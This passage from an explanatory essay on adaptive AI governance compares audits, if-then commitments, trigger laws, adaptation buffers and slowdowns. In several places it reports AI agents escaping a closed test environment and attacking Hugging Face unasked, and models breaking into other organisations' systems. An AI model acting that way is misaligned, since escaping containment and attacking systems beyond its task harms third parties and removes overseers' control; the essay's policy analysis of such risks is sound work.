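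Audits could reveal problems that a company has missed or hidden. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois was the first state to require them. New York removed the audit requirement from its bill before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. An earlier version of California's bill would have delayed audits until 2030, because the state Assembly considered the AI auditing industry too "nascent" to meet demand.

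Illinois avoided some of the mistakes in the steamboat law of 1838. The auditor and the company cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, so it can look for a lenient one, as steamboat owners could with inspectors. The auditor mainly checks whether the company has followed its own safety plan, which may be poor. If AI capabilities double every four months, they will double three times between yearly audits.

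California may soon go further. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Governor Newsom asked state agencies to recommend stronger rules, including some from a bill he vetoed in 2024. The recommendations came out on 18 November, 130 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that they would widen incident reporting and require independent testing during training as well as before release. Newsom has also signed a law creating a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, but the recommendations still need legislation.

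### Making decisions in advance

An *if-then commitment* is a promise to take a stated action if a stated warning sign appears. For example, a company might promise that if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would make sure ordinary users could not easily get that help. The company makes the slow decision while it still has time, much as stock exchanges do when they set rules for automatic trading halts.

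Anthropic kept a promise of this kind in May 2025. It could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give substantial help to someone trying to make such a weapon, so it released the model with the stricter protections it had planned for that situation, without waiting for proof that they were needed.

#### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two main thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The company must have safeguards before it releases a model that reaches "High", and also during development if the model reaches "Critical". In cybersecurity, a Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

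On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical on 1 September. Two days later, the company began releasing a version that refuses requests for advanced hacking help and limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

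The commitment seems to have affected what OpenAI did. The company acted on a suspicion before the public had the model and accepted some delay. But it also set the threshold, tested the model and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. Outsiders had only two days between the announcement and the first release to question that decision.

The threshold also covered only part of the danger, because it measured only how well a model could hack. The attack on Hugging Face happened because agents got out of a test and did something nobody had asked them to do. A model can cause that kind of trouble without hacking well enough to count as Critical. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face almost four weeks before the company announced that Astra might have reached the threshold.

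#### Anthropic's pause pledge

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. A new policy dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

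The new condition removes much of the promise's value, because competitors are most likely to be close behind when everyone is rushing, which is also when a pause would be most useful. There is still a reasonable argument for the change. If a careful company stops and its competitors continue, they may build the dangerous model anyway, and the careful company will have less influence over what happens next.

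The promise was also a poor guide to Anthropic's behaviour. Six months after dropping it, the company suspended some of its riskier training because its models had broken into other organisations' systems. A company may pause without having promised to, or drop a promise before keeping it becomes difficult.

In *Adaptive AI Laws*, Skladany criticises if-then commitments because they don't cover every company, carry no penalties and let private companies decide what is safe enough. The state laws partly fix the first two problems. They require large developers to publish a safety plan, and New York and Illinois can fine a company that breaks its own plan. But a company may change the plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California's law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge, but the law did not stop the company from doing so.

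#### Laws that wait for a trigger

Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, proposes that legislatures make the commitments instead. They could pass laws now that take effect only if a specified event happens. For example, unemployment benefits could rise automatically if AI caused large job losses, or safety rules could become stricter as models became more capable. Companies would know in advance what to expect, and legislators would not have to agree on which future was likely.

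The United States already has a law like this. Since 1970 it has provided extra weeks of unemployment benefits, without a new vote in Congress, in any state where the share of insured workers claiming benefits reaches 5 percent and is at least 20 percent higher than in the two previous years. But this measure counts only people who receive ordinary benefits, and a smaller share of unemployed people receive them now than when Congress chose this measure. The threshold has therefore become harder to reach, even in a bad recession.

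A trigger for AI could become outdated much faster. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. If developers needed a third as much computing power each year to reach the same ability, after two years they could match a model at the legal limit with a ninth of the computing power, and the law would not cover the new model. Reuel and Undheim (2024), in *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, raise this problem about a similar threshold in the EU. They also expect some companies to train models just below the limit. From 2027, a California agency must review the state's definitions every year, but the legislature still has to pass any change.

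California's November recommendations would also let the state order a company to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. Having this power in advance could save a lot of time, as long as the law makes clear what counts as an emergency. American workplace regulators have struggled to use the emergency powers they already have. Officials would also need to learn of the danger, and they can't shut down copies that people have already downloaded.

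### Using the adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, proposed adaptation buffers in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). Each dangerous capability tends to appear first in a few expensive models, then becomes cheaper to reproduce. Keeping it rare would require governments to control more and more people. Toner would instead use the time before it spreads, the adaptation buffer, to prepare.

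*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how fast costs can fall. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3.

#### Avoid, defend, remedy

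Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into stages, so that people can look for ways to interrupt it at each one. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Their proposals concern the last three stages. *Avoidance* makes dangerous use less likely, *defence* stops the use from causing the initial harm, and *remedy* limits the wider effects.

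They illustrate this with a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer, hoping to steal designs and sell them to another country. The manufacturer could make staff contact details harder to find, which is avoidance. It could defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails and requiring a second person to approve access to secret files. As a remedy, it could keep some false designs on its servers, so a thief would not know which to trust.

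These measures work whichever AI model the criminal uses, and most also work against criminals who don't use AI. But Bernardi and colleagues say that planning should begin by describing how a particular harm could happen. That still requires some prediction, so their method is useful only against kinds of attack that people can imagine. They also warn that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some of the damage could be permanent.

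The US defence research agency DARPA used a buffer well when it began a competition in 2023 to build AI systems that find and repair software flaws, before criminals had comparable tools. In the final, in August 2025, the competitors' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws.

#### How long is the buffer?

The gap between the best closed models and the best open ones, which anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long a buffer will last. In November 2024 Epoch AI estimated that open models were about a year behind. In October 2025, using a different measure, it estimated an average of about three months. Both estimates are for general ability, so the gap for a particular dangerous skill may be longer or shorter.

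More recent test scores still show a gap, but they don't measure it in months. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with 58 points, while Xiaomi said its open model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, according to SiliconANGLE.

Three months is very little time for software maintainers who were already falling behind on the flaws that Anthropic reported. Defences against disease can take longer. Scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines unusually fast, but the first authorisation of a fully tested vaccine in a Western country still came almost 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published.

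Companies can lengthen the buffer with a *staged release*, giving a model to more people step by step, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But the buffer can end suddenly if someone steals or leaks the model. Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, and within a week someone had posted it publicly.

A short buffer is therefore most useful for finishing work that people have already begun. Governments can use it to distribute a security patch if the organisations that need the patch already have technical staff, but they can't build a public health system in three months.

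### Starting strict and relaxing later

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to insert DNA from one organism into another. Some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus could escape from a laboratory and spread cancer, though nobody had evidence that this would happen. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone the riskiest experiments, and as far as anyone knows, everyone did.

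In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the experiments, with stricter precautions for those that might be more dangerous. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biology, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976. These banned some experiments and allowed others only in highly secure laboratories or with weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the lab.

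Researchers then tested one of the worst fears directly by putting the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria in a maximum-security laboratory and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed few special precautions.

*Averting Catastrophe* (1986), by the political scientists Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse, analyses this history and describes a more sophisticated form of trial and error. Regulators first protect people against the worst plausible outcome, then test the most important uncertainties and adjust the rules as they learn. In ordinary trial and error, people discover that a rule is too weak when someone gets hurt, whereas under this approach they are more likely to discover that a rule is too strict, which is usually easier to correct.

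Excessive strictness still hindered research. In 1978 a Harvard team had to take its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory because it could not get access to a suitable one in the United States. The Asilomar meeting also did not cover deliberate misuse, which is a large part of the concern about AI.

Several features of biology in the 1970s made this approach easier. The NIH could threaten to withdraw a laboratory's funding, and relatively few laboratories were doing the work. Congress considered several bills on the subject but passed none, so the NIH could change its guidelines without a new law. By contrast, leading AI companies do not depend on government grants, and they stand to lose a lot of money if they are delayed.

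It is also harder to show that an AI system is safe enough to justify relaxing the rules. The biologists could test their worst fear in a secure laboratory. OpenAI's closed test environment was supposed to serve a similar purpose, but its agents got out. The bacteria also changed little while scientists studied them, whereas an AI developer may replace a model before researchers finish testing it.

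Strict rules can also last longer than the evidence justifies, as happened with the long pause in American approvals for irradiated food. A government could reduce this risk by making a rule expire on a fixed date unless officials renew it. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends regular review as the default for new technologies, along with separate planning for unlikely but extreme risks. That combination seems sensible for AI, because the few rules that guard against irreversible harm should not expire automatically.

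### Slowing the technology

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for international cooperation. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Earlier that month, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could "kill all humans", and CalMatters reports that his former colleagues quickly agreed.

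If AI developed more slowly, less would change while a regulator worked on its response. If a harm's doubling time rose from four months to eight, the harm would grow 2.8-fold during a one-year response instead of eightfold. Halving the response time would have the same effect, but governments have rarely managed that.

The 1974 pause on DNA experiments shows that scientists can agree to stop for a while. It lasted about seven months, covered a short list of experiments and ended with a meeting to decide what to do next. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, made a much broader request in an open letter, asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, but no leading laboratory stopped.

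A slowdown by only the leading companies could use up the adaptation buffer. Suppose open models are three months behind. If the leaders halve their speed and open developers keep their pace, the open models will catch up in six months. Dangerous capabilities would arrive later than without the slowdown, but defenders would have no early access to them. This calculation may be too pessimistic, because open developers learn from the leaders and would probably slow down somewhat too.

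President Trump makes a similar objection about countries. He wants faster development because of competition from China and has called the demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy". The worry is legitimate, since a country that slows down alone may lose influence over how others use the technology. But this is mainly an objection to slowing down alone, and Amodei's proposal includes international cooperation. The harder question is whether each government could check that the other was keeping to an agreement.

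Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied in September that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. A company can delay a product by itself, but it loses customers by waiting, so it will probably wait less than would be best for everyone else.

A slowdown would also delay any benefits of AI, such as helping researchers find new medicines. An agreement among the largest AI companies to advance more slowly could protect them from smaller competitors. It might break competition law unless a government approved it, and officials would then have to make sure it served the public and not just the companies.

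California's recommendations include a narrower limit, which would let the state cap *recursive self-improvement*. Random Lengths News describes this as a model designing its own successor without human input. A cap would target the process that could shorten every doubling time and leave ordinary uses of AI alone. But companies already use AI, directed by people, for much of their research, and there may be no obvious point at which human input becomes too small. A company could also move the work to another state.

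A slowdown would be easier to defend if it had a fixed end and a plan for using the time, such as training auditors or patching flaws.

### Which step does each measure speed up?

| Measure | Effect on the response loop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident reports** | The government detects harm sooner | Many serious incidents don't count |
| **Audits** | Outsiders detect problems the company missed | There are few auditors, and companies choose them |
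| **If-then commitments** | The company decides sooner | It can rewrite or drop the promise |
| **Trigger laws** | The legislature decides in advance | The trigger can become outdated |
| **Emergency shutdown powers** | The government carries out a remedy sooner | They don't reach copies people have downloaded |
| **Adaptation buffer** | Defenders start on the remedy before the danger spreads | It may last only a few months |
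| **Starting strict** | Regulators correct a rule before its mistakes hurt many people | Strict rules delay benefits and may outlast the danger |
| **Slowing the technology** | Every step has more time | It requires agreement between rivals |

The measures mostly work together. A trigger law is useless if nobody reports the event that should set it off, and an early report achieves little if officials then spend two years deciding what to do. A government that could afford only one should probably start with reporting, because it costs little, restricts almost nothing, and would help officials choose sensible triggers and audits later.

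These measures do little to speed up the search for the cause of a harm. The reports can be very brief, and the three state laws do not set up a permanent investigator like those who study plane crashes. Such an investigator could be set up without anyone predicting the accident. It could start on the first day and decide for itself how far back to look, unlike the outsiders whom OpenAI invited after the attack on Hugging Face.
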